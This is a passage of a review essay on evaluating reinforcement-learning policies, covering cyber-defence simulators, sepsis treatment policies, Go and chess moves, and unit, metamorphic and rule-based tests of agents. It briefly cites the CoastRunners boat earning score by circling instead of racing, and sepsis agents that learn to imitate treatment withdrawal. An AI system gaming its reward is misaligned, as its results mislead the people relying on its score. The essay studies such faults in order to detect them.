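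The tables also contain exceptions. In the 50-host network with the defender moving first and no decoys available, the dense negative reward scored 8.30, compared with 12.68 for the sparse positive reward and 14.31 for the positive-negative one. The advantage of the sparse positive reward is small in MiniCAGE, where its 95% confidence interval (1.24 to 1.34) overlaps slightly with that of the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51). The evidence for sparse rewards is strongest in the larger Yawning Titan networks with decoys.

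### Identical actions, different returns

A later challenge in the same series, CAGE 4, has five agents that each defend part of a larger network for 500 steps. Actions take time, and a restore takes five steps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that it discards any command sent to a busy agent without reporting an error. If the discarded command is a restore, the simulator still deducts a point, a penalty that is not listed in the challenge's published reward tables.

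Two well-known defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, include a check that stops them from sending commands while busy. Rice and colleagues switched the checks off and ran each defender on the same 100 episodes as before. H-MARL's average return fell by 145.98 points, from −136.43 to −282.41. The drop exactly matched the average number of discarded restores per episode, and the simulator carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. KEEP's average return fell by 99.58 points, which the charge for discarded restores explains within the margin of error.

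The restore penalty matters even with the checks on. KEEP made about 77 restores per episode, and the penalties for them made up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL made 37, which accounted for 27.3% of its loss. Restore penalties accounted for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders, so the ranking is a misleading measure of how well each keeps intruders out. Some penalty is still reasonable, because restoring a host interrupts someone's work.

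Much of the remaining variation came from chance. KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities, and the challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 episodes with four different seeds for the policy. They attribute 88.9% of the variance in episode outcomes to the policy's random choices and their consequences, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. Excluding the five most variable episodes lowered the share to 72.0%. Two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points on average, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

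Removing KEEP's randomness, so that it always took its most probable action, lowered its average return from −187.32 to −552.22. An operator who removed the randomness to make the agent more predictable would deploy a much worse defender than the one the developer tested.

Rice and colleagues also checked whether each of KEEP's restores was justified. In 45.6% of restores, the host was actually compromised just before the restore finished. In 71.6%, an alert had flagged the host since its last clean-up. The first measure uses information the defender did not have, while the second counts responses to false alarms as justified. Their first attempt at the true-state figure was close to zero because their software had recorded each host's state after the restore had cleaned it. This is much the same timing error that hides compromises within a step.

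More accurate restores did not bring a higher return. The researchers added a rule that used the true state of the network to order restores only on compromised hosts. With this rule, 65.2% of executed restores hit a compromised host, up from 45.6%, but the average return was 333 points lower than KEEP's, mainly because the rule kept sending restores to busy agents. When the researchers made the rule wait until an agent was free, the agents carried out exactly the same actions as before, and the return was about level with KEEP's.

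### Similar returns, different strategies

Agents can also reach similar returns by defending in different ways. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, analysed the entries to the CAGE 2 competition. Each entry faced two active attackers: B-line, which starts with information about the network and heads straight for the operational server, and Meander, which explores and tries to take over every host on the way. The table shows the three top-ranked entries in 100-step episodes, with returns given as the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

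| Entry | Main tactic | Return against B-line | Return against Meander | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the attacker and remove it | −13.8 | −16.6 | −15.2 |
| 2 | Decoys, mostly of four kinds | −11.4 | −19.4 | −15.4 |
| 3 | Decoys of six kinds | −12.8 | −17.7 | −15.2 |

The means are almost equal, but Entry 2 did best against B-line and worst against Meander, while Entry 1 did the reverse. Decoys work well against an attacker that persists with a fixed plan, because the defender can set one up in one step and the attacker usually needs at least two to discover the trick. An owner who expects one kind of attacker has good reason to prefer one entry, but can't tell from the mean which one it is.

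Kiely and colleagues compared strategies by the share of each type of action, and they warn that this method has limits. Entries 1 and 5 had similar shares, but their strategies may still have differed, because the shares don't include the situations in which each agent acted. A large difference in shares does show that two policies differ.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) provides a more recent case from CAGE 4. It introduces TERLA, an extension that lets one neural network defend computer networks of different sizes. The agent chooses among five general instructions, such as re-imaging the most compromised host, and a separate program finds the target. Over 100 episodes, a team of TERLA agents had an average return of −2,773, compared with −2,825 for standard PPO agents. The standard deviation across episodes was about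 900, so the 52-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Their behaviour differed much more. TERLA agents acted 6–7% of the time, and the standard agents about a third of the time. Each CAGE 4 episode has three mission phases, and different parts of the network matter most in each. Only the standard agents were trained with a reward that depended on the phase, yet they behaved in roughly the same way throughout, while TERLA agents changed their mix of actions more between phases.

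The cause of these differences is hard to determine because TERLA agents had a different training reward and a different list of actions, and they waited for each action to finish before choosing another. The standard agents did not wait, so the simulator may have discarded some of their actions, and part of their loss may have been penalties for discarded restores. If so, one team could have defended the network better than the other despite their matching returns. Neither team was a strong defender. On the same challenge, KEEP scores around −190 and doing nothing scores about −6,650.

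### Gaps in common practice

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 prominent papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. The most common pitfall, in 71.2% of papers, was failing to show clearly that training had settled on a stable policy. Two-thirds of the papers did not adequately analyse how results varied between training runs, and 40.9% tested agents in environments that were too simple. These figures include papers in which a pitfall was only partly present. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, so the percentages describe security research more broadly.

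McFadden and colleagues also showed how much an unstated assumption about move order can matter. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE with a fixed order of moves, then swapped the order in testing. The average return fell from −17.2 to −72.7 for agents trained to move before the attacker, but only from −15.8 to −21.0 for those trained to move second. Even experts can be confused about the default order. McFadden and colleagues describe defender first as the original, while Bates and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, describe attacker first as the standard in CAGE 2.

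Changing the attacker lowered scores even more. Defenders trained against B-line scored −19.0 against it but −104.1 against Meander. Training against a mixture of attackers raised the score against Meander to −79.2 but lowered the score against B-line.

The practitioners at the November 2025 workshop recommended measuring what happens to the network as well as the reward. Hicks and colleagues suggest recording how often hosts are attacked, which hosts and by what kind of attack, along with where the defender acts and how its actions are distributed. They recommend taking this information from the simulator itself, independently of the reward and of what the agent observes. Other recommendations address the faults described above:

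- Give actions realistic durations and let them overlap.
- Avoid strict turns, or test how much the policy depends on them.
- Vary the attackers, and let some of them adapt.
- Give the defender only the information that real monitoring tools could provide.
- Train several agents with different random seeds.

This is expert opinion, not a test of whether such measurements improve deployment decisions. It is also not independent of the experiments, because Hicks and Bates led both the workshop report and the study of reward functions, and both worked on the survey of pitfalls. The CAGE 4 audit, the TERLA experiments and the competition analysis come from other groups, so the general finding that return and behaviour can diverge is better supported than any particular recommendation about rewards.

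### Beyond simulated networks

Rice and colleagues know of no network defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet been able to compare return with behaviour on a live network. The nearest evidence comes from a UK defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a test environment with virtual machines and real hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay a report that the move had some success after much engineering work.

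The ground-truth score cannot be used on a live network because it requires knowing exactly which hosts are compromised, and a skilled intruder may go unnoticed for months. Bates and colleagues therefore intend it for evaluation and reward design in simulators. A partial substitute might be an exercise in which hired testers attack the network and log every host they enter.

The size of each effect also depends on the simulator. H-MARL's loss of 145.98 points depends on a charging rule in CAGE 4, and Rice and colleagues make no claims about simulators built on different control software. CAGE 2 could not produce the same fault because its actions finish within a single step.

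The same problems can occur outside network defence, although these studies did not test other fields. Any simulator that calculates rewards only at the end of a step can miss a brief event, such as a robot arm striking someone and pulling back before the step ends. In any system whose actions last longer than a step, a command can be mistaken for a completed action. An evaluator can check for both problems by recording the system's state during each step and logging every command alongside the action carried out.

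## What counts as sensible behaviour

In the CAGE 4 audit, Rice and colleagues counted far more of KEEP's restores as justified when they judged them by the alerts than when they judged the same restores by the true state of the network. Evaluators therefore have to choose a standard before they can say whether a policy behaves sensibly, and they use at least four.

### Four standards

| Standard | Question for the evaluator | How a bad policy can pass |
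|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Would an expert have done the same? | The experts are wrong, or the match is a coincidence |
| Rules and limits | Did the action break a stated rule? | No rule covers the situation |
| Intended goal | Did the action help bring about what people want from the system? | A reckless action turned out well by luck |
| Defensibility | Can an expert who sees what the policy saw find a good reason for the action? | The expert's reason has nothing to do with why the policy acted |

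Agreement is the easiest of these to calculate when records of experts' decisions exist. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) counts how often a policy picks the dose the clinician gave. *medR* (2026) counts matches only among patients who survived, and takes high agreement as a sign that the agent has learned safe and effective behaviour. But some survivors would have recovered on other doses, so a match with their treatment is fairly weak evidence.

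For rules and limits, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose a separate count for each limit as well as an overall total. For limit $j$, the count over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$J_j = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_j(s_t, a_t)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The arithmetic is trivial once the limits exist. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that operators often take safety limits for granted and never specify them. Written rules also change. The 2026 edition of the international sepsis guidelines, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), has 129 statements, and 46 of them cover matters that earlier guidelines did not address.

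Whether an action serves the intended goal matters most and is the hardest to observe, because the action's effect may come late and mix with the effects of many others. Defensibility is a weaker requirement, since an expert may prefer another action and still accept the one the policy took. For example, a network defender who would have restored the server at once could accept Agent A's wait for a second bad reading as a guard against false alarms.

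An action can be sensible in any of these senses without being optimal, which means that no other action has a higher expected return. Agent A's wait is defensible but not optimal, since restoring a step earlier would have scored higher. The boat in CoastRunners had the opposite problem, because it earned a high score by circling for targets instead of racing.

An action is safe if its risk of serious harm is acceptably low. A policy can be safe without being useful, as with a self-driving car that never leaves its parking space.

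An action is explainable if someone can give an accurate account of how the policy arrived at it. The complete explanation for Agent B's restores is that B restores at every fifth step, and that is the reason to reject B. Some explanations also play no part in the choice. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model proposes doses that clinicians might give, and a separate program selects the one with the highest estimated long-term value. The system writes its rationale only after that selection, so the text can't influence the treatment, but a persuasive rationale is also no evidence of why the program chose the dose.

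### The test oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to determine whether a result is right or wrong. For a calculator, the oracle is arithmetic. Many decisions that people want to hand to reinforcement learning have no oracle, because nobody knows the right action.

Sensible treatment is hard to define for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors give fluids through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional target as a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 mmHg, but says that a single target now looks inappropriate and that experts still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, attribute the difficulty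 of judging learned treatments to the poor medical understanding of sepsis. A patient's outcome doesn't show whether the treatment was sensible either, because a patient who dies may have had the best available treatment, and no one sees what another dose would have done.

Each of the four standards is a partial substitute for the missing oracle. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* created unsafe recommendations for a simulated ward by choosing doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had an independent panel of specialists check them. This method works for gross errors but can't determine which of two plausible doses is better. Testers can sometimes check a policy without knowing the right answer, for instance by testing whether it treats equivalent situations alike.

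### Unfamiliar moves in Go and chess

Board games have an oracle, the final result, but it is available only when the game ends. In 2016, move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol made observers suspect an operator's mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Judged by agreement with experts, it failed about as badly as a move can. It broke no rule, and AlphaGo won, although one win is thin evidence about one move. The move became easier to defend over time, as professionals found good reasons for it.

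Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own, and AlphaGo answered with several moves that commentators correctly thought were mistakes. AlphaGo lost the game. Experts were surprised both times, so no one could have distinguished the brilliant move from the bad ones by the experts' surprise alone.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn the ideas behind its play. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns linked to its choices of plan. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games contained but human games did not adequately account for. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions built around these patterns,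 then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on a new set of positions.

Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that an action may have a learnable reason even when an expert can't find one. A reviewer's verdict on a policy may therefore depend on whether they spend ten seconds or an afternoon studying a strange move.

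### The AI Clinician

Researchers can't test a sepsis treatment policy by running it to the end and checking the result, as they can with a game. Because trial and error on patients was out of the question, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on hospital records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of data per patient into four-hour steps and sorted each step into one of 750 groups by the patient's condition. The policy had 25 possible actions, which combined five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

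The researchers built a crude simulator by counting, in 80% of the Boston records, how often patients moved from one group to another after each action. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death. An algorithm called policy iteration then calculated how good the current policy was in every group, switched each group to its best action, and repeated this until the policy stopped improving. The researchers built 500 such models, used the remaining Boston records to choose one, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

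The median value estimated from those records was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses happened to be close to the recommended ones.

Agreement with the clinicians would have been a poor test of this policy. They gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, so a policy that never gave one would match them on that yes-or-no choice just as often. The AI Clinician could match them at most 87% of the time, even if it recommended the drug every time they used it.

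Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models. They suspected that this was due to the estimation method, which gives most weight to patients whose recorded treatment matched the policy and almost none to the rest. A policy can therefore go almost unevaluated on the hardest cases if it departs from what the clinicians did.

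They also built their own version, using one-hour time steps and 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Its best policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians. But when they plotted its output for one patient, the recommendation was no treatment during much of a 15-hour stretch in which blood pressure was below 65.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the example was a single cherry-picked patient and came from a different model trained on different patients. They noted that the human clinicians had also let the patient's blood pressure stay around 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any extra vasopressor, which suggests that relevant circumstances were missing from the record. They said the no-drug policy scored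 well because it could be evaluated only on patients healthy enough to need no drugs, and that the AI Clinician's score could not be inflated in the same way because it gave more vasopressor than the human clinicians did.

The reply explains the no-drug result well. It is less convincing on the general point, because Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where the policy and the clinicians differ, and those are the decisions where using the policy would change a patient's care.

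Part of the dispute was about which standard to apply. Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include blood pressure, and considered it plainly harmful to give vasopressors to a patient whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that patients care about survival. Trials of different pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. Because the critics were defending a treatment rule while the developers were aiming for survival, counting the hours that blood pressure was below 65 could not have settled the dispute.

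Rare treatments were another worry. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that common treatments for the sickest patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones may have high but noisy estimates. Suppose survival earns a reward of 100 and death −100, and 60% of patients in some group survive whatever the dose. The usual dose, given to hundreds of patients, will have an average reward near 20. If only five patients received some unusual dose, there is an 8% chance that all five survived, giving that dose an average of 100. With 750 groups and 25 actions, some rare doses are bound to score highly by chance, and an algorithm that picks the highest average will choose them.

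Komorowski and colleagues had removed the rarest actions for this reason. In 513 of the 750 groups, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. In the other 237, the policy recommended something that clinicians did at most 5% of the time. Some of those recommendations could be discoveries and others noise, and the frequencies don't distinguish them.

The four-hour steps have the same weakness as network simulators that miss a compromise within a step. Blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within four hours. The summary may then show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the policy may learn to give it to such patients. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the finer steps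 did best overall. Shorter steps may not fully solve the problem, however. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* finds that training on any fixed schedule can leave a policy unable to cope with irregular timing, and that tests on records divided in the same way cannot detect the fault.

### Four hazards defined by clinicians

Neither side in 2019 had checked the AI Clinician systematically for dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did so in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They drew four hazards from expert opinion and the medical literature, then searched 984,269 decision points in the Boston data for patients at risk of each. Pressures in the table are in mmHg.

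| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Share in which clinicians took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with low pressure in both the arteries and the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of surplus fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

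In total, clinicians took a hazardous action 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, about 7% less often. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained version recommended a hazardous action 18,929 times, 12% less often than clinicians took one.

This is much better evidence than one patient's chart, but it also shows how hard a limit is to interpret. When experts break a rule in more than half of the cases where it applies, either they are making many mistakes or the rule flags decisions made for good reasons. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less ill in other respects, and suggest that they may have tolerated it knowingly. Patients with some kinds of brain haemorrhage may need high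 blood pressure. A policy that breaks the rule less often than doctors do may therefore be safer, or it may lack information the doctors had.

The improvement from retraining was also modest. A filter that blocked the four actions would have brought the count to zero, though someone would still have to decide which dose to give instead. Festor and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients after hazardous decisions. Three of them had also helped build the original system.

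### Familiar actions and divided experts

A familiar action chosen for a bad reason is harder to spot than a strange action chosen for a good one, such as Move 37, because nothing prompts a reviewer to look. For example, doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from dying patients and concentrate on comfort, but the records show a very sick person receiving no drugs. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes agents that learn to copy this withdrawal, and warns that standard metrics cannot detect the problem because they reward imitation. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some end-of-life patients probably remained in their data despite efforts to exclude them.

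Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, make the general point that a person and a model can reach the same decision by different reasoning. Measuring agreement does not reveal the difference. Neither does quickly asking an expert whether a decision is defensible, since the expert may supply the missing reason, such as the family's wishes, without realising that the policy had no information about it. Comparing cases works better. If the policy also withholds drugs from equally sick patients who are very likely to recover, comfort care was not its reason.

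Gaps in the data can make a bad reason look good. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of a patient's unrecorded loss of body fluid. The recorded figures might lead a system to recommend more fluid even though a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. An expert who reviewed only the figures might approve the recommendation.

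Experts also disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of specialists would give a certain patient a vasopressor and 40% would wait. A policy that always gives the drug agrees with a randomly chosen specialist 60% of the time, and no policy can do better. A policy that matches the specialists' split by giving the drug at random 60% of the time agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An agreement score of 60% could therefore mean a faultless policy or a mediocre one, depending on how divided the experts are. Defensibility is a better criterion when experts are split, because both choices can pass, but for the same reason it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

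Clinicians disagree about what would persuade them to trust a model's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), intensive-care clinicians considered advice from a model based on the AI Clinician. Some dismissed recommendations for early vasopressors as nonsensical. Some wanted a randomised trial before trusting the system, and one would have preferred a model that imitated clinicians.

### Surprise as a reason to investigate

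This reliance on experts is open to a serious objection. People use reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment because they think current practice is poor. If the evaluation counts every departure from current practice as a fault, the best possible result is a policy that does what doctors already do, and there is no reason to build it.

The usual reply is that a surprising action should prompt an investigation rather than a conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* treats the output of most such systems as a source of hypotheses rather than prescriptions. An investigation may take a few minutes of computing in a board game, but it can take years in medicine, as recent work on vasopressin shows.

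Vasopressin is a second vasopressor that doctors may add when norepinephrine, the usual first choice, isn't enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to start it. Their design avoids several of the faults that Jeter and colleagues alleged in the AI Clinician. It uses one-hour steps and makes a single yes-or-no decision, and its reward includes blood pressure and other short-term signs as well as survival. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and checked it on records from 227 other hospitals.

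In those other hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The policy would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy's advice (95% interval, 9% to 27%).

The policy's recommendations differed from the doctors' decisions for more than half of the patients. This broke no firm rule, because guidelines only suggest considering vasopressin when blood pressure responds poorly to norepinephrine. An expert could defend the policy with the mortality figures, but it could still have failed to serve the goal. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in mortality.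 Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (November 2026) reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. These findings don't rule out a benefit from choosing the right moment for each patient, but they are a bad sign for a policy that mainly recommends using the drug sooner and far more often.

A hospital that had rejected the advice because doctors found it strange would have been right only by luck. Adopting it based on the records would probably have gained the hospital nothing. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most intensive-care systems are still in development or validation, so they have yet to face such a test.

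An expert panel can't investigate every surprising decision when a policy disagrees with doctors on half of its patients. Reviewers can group the surprises by type, such as "starts vasopressin while the norepinephrine dose is low", and investigate each type once, starting with those that could do the most harm. They also need to include some unsurprising decisions in the sample, or they will miss an agent that has learned to stop treating very sick patients.

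## Testing individual decisions

Experts disagree about many sepsis doses, but in some situations almost anyone who knows the task would choose the same action. A tester can set up one of those situations and check whether the policy chooses it too.

### Situations with an agreed answer

Programmers check software with unit tests, which run one small piece of a program on an input for which the programmer already knows the correct output. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests of this kind for agents that play Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They earn 20 points for each soup served and nothing for anything else.

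The researchers listed situations that a competent player should be able to handle. They turned each one into an exact starting position, with a response that would be obvious to a person and a time limit for making it. They then watched the trained agents and played against their weak spots to find more situations. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
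| The agent is holding an object that is no use at the moment | Put it down |
| The partner holds the same object and is closer to using it | Put it down |
| The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

Each situation needs several versions, because a learned policy may act differently when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the position of an unused plate. Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times. They dropped the few situations where the right answer was unclear. For example, when the partner is empty-handed, fetching an onion and fetching a dish can be equally reasonable.

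No trained agent scored above 65%. To check that the tests were fair, the researchers ran a hand-designed planning program, which scored 86% on unusual kitchen states and 95% on unusual partners. It scored 75% on tests meant to require memory of the partner's earlier behaviour. Since the program has almost no memory, those tests are probably easier to pass without memory than their designers intended.

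The test scores sometimes improved when the average reward did not. Starting training episodes from positions in human games raised almost all the test scores, but the average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at reward would have had no reason to keep that change. In other comparisons, the two measures rose and fell together.

The two invented network defenders show why the versions matter. One test gives the defender two readings that show a compromise and passes it if it restores the server. Another gives it two clean readings and passes it if it does nothing. Agent A passes both at any step. Agent B restores the server at every fifth step, whatever the readings are, so it passes only the compromise test at step 5 and only the clean test at step 6. Over many starting steps, B passes 20% of the compromise tests and 80% of the clean ones,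 the same rates expected from a defender that restores at random a fifth of the time.

### Metamorphic tests

Testers can't write a test by hand for a situation where nobody knows the right action, which is the test oracle problem again. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. It should return the same result for (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*), and a tester can check this without knowing the correct sum.

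For a policy $\pi$ and two situations $x$ and $y$, the general form is

$$r_{\text{in}}(x, y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_{\text{out}}(\pi(x), \pi(y))$$

Here $r_{\text{in}}$ describes how the situations are related, and $r_{\text{out}}$ describes how the actions should be related. A relation may require the action to stay the same or to change. In *Gimitest*, a software tool for testing policies, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a spacecraft that should use more thrust to land when gravity is stronger.

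Two relations are enough to expose Agent B, provided the tester can feed it scripted readings:

- **Readings:** keep the step number and change both readings from clean to compromised. The action should change.
- **Clock:** keep the readings and change the step number. The action should stay the same.

Agent B violates the readings relation at every step. It violates the clock relation whenever one of the two step numbers is a multiple of five and the other isn't. Agent A satisfies both. The tester can check these relations without deciding whether waiting for a second bad reading is better than restoring at once.

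Passing is weak evidence, though, because a perverse defender that restored clean servers and left compromised ones alone would satisfy both relations. Gross and colleagues note that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The tester could catch the perverse defender by requiring that bad readings make a restore more likely, but that means specifying more about the right action.

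A violation can also mean that the relation is wrong. In the invented example, restoring a compromised server at step 100 loses one point and prevents the loss of another. A policy that restores at step 50 but not at step 100 therefore violates the clock relation without scoring lower.

Testers can also check whether a policy that copes with a hard situation copes with an easier version of it. Gross and colleagues took this idea from 2022 work by Eniser and colleagues and applied it to Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They found over 100 cases in which the policy kept the pole up from one starting angle but failed from a smaller one. However, a smaller angle is not necessarily easier, because a pole that leans right while swinging left may be easier to save from a larger lean.

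### Querying a planner's predictions

Some agents predict what will happen before they act, so testers can check their predictions as well as their actions. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) did this by adapting CheckList, a method for testing language software in which testers write templates that generate thousands of test sentences.

The agent played Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce troops that march towards the enemy and fight automatically. The agent chose its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. One learned component picked out promising purchases, another predicted the state of the game after each purchase, and a third estimated the chance of winning from that state.

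Lam and colleagues stored these predictions in a database that testers could search for rule violations. A prediction could break a rule within a single state, such as by showing troops with no building to produce them, or between two states, such as by showing a base regaining health, which is impossible in this game. A rule could also be a symmetry, and therefore a metamorphic relation. For example, if the tester swaps the two lanes, the predictions for them should swap too.

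The agent won 80–90% of its games against other learned agents. Its developers examined one game it lost, in which it made 29 decisions and predicted 103,520 state transitions.

| Rule of the game | Predictions that broke it |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base cannot regain health | 26,540 |
| A base cannot lose health to a player with no buildings | 6,311 |
| The agent's own top base cannot regain health | 2,403 |
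| Immortals, a type of troop, need a building to produce them | 663 |

In more than a quarter of the predicted transitions, the enemy's top base regained health. Of the 663 impossible states with immortals, 611 came from the last decision before the agent lost. The agent rarely bought immortals, and the developers suspect it had too little experience with them.

Seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning but didn't know the game then wrote their own rules after a 30-minute tutorial. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 were usually true, and 16 were wrong. A tester should therefore check a newcomer's rule before treating a violation as the agent's error.

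These counts do not measure bad decisions. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes which purchase looks best. For example, an agent that overstates the enemy's health by the same amount for every option will still choose correctly. Lam and colleagues did not report how often the errors changed a purchase. Their method also needs predictions that people can read, and the PPO agents in the network-defence studies have no search tree to provide them.

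### Rules mined from the policy

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that starts with what a policy already does and checks whether the policy does the same in equivalent situations. It does not use a search tree. The researchers tested it on agents for the maze game PAC-Man and for simulated driving.

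First, a program records 600 episodes and looks for rules that describe the policy's choices, such as "don't go north if there is a wall and no food to the north". It keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases. A person then supplies metamorphic relations, which are used to derive new rules from these. In PAC-Man, the maze can be rotated, so the rule about north yields rules about east, south and west. In driving, a rule about changing to the left lane yields one about the right lane.

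Next, the software runs the policy while enforcing the generalised rules, blocking actions they forbid and imposing actions they require. If the average return rises significantly, Tappler and colleagues count this as a weakness in the policy, because it had learned a good decision in one situation but not in equivalent ones. For example, an agent that has learned not to walk into northern walls but still walks into eastern ones wastes steps, and it loses a point for every step it takes.

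The table gives the share of rule sets that revealed a weakness. For comparison, the researchers also blocked or forced actions at random and tested random rules similar to the mined ones in length and content.

| Task | Random actions | Random rules | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six PAC-Man levels | 0–2% | 0–4% | 8–16% |
| Highway | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Fast highway | 7% | 20% | 12% |
| Merging | 9% | 24% | 16% |
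| Intersection | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Roundabout | 1% | 6% | 11% |

LEGIBLE did best in PAC-Man, where the symmetry is obvious. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their driving relations may not fit the tasks well, or that the policies had other faults. For example, left and right are not really interchangeable where one lane is about to merge into another. The 5% for the highway task is weak evidence, because at the study's 5% significance level, a few useless rule sets will seem to help by chance.

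Stronger evidence that the policies had real faults comes from enforcing several helpful rules together. This raised the average return from 1,591 to 2,014 in the full-size PAC-Man level with capsules and from 48 to 194 on the fast highway, while training the agents for twice as long gave only 1,552 and 74. At the intersection, the rules raised the average return only slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7.

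The easier-version tests of Eniser and colleagues came three years before LEGIBLE, although the paper calls LEGIBLE the first metamorphic testing method for reinforcement learning. LEGIBLE adds a way to get candidate rules from the policy itself.

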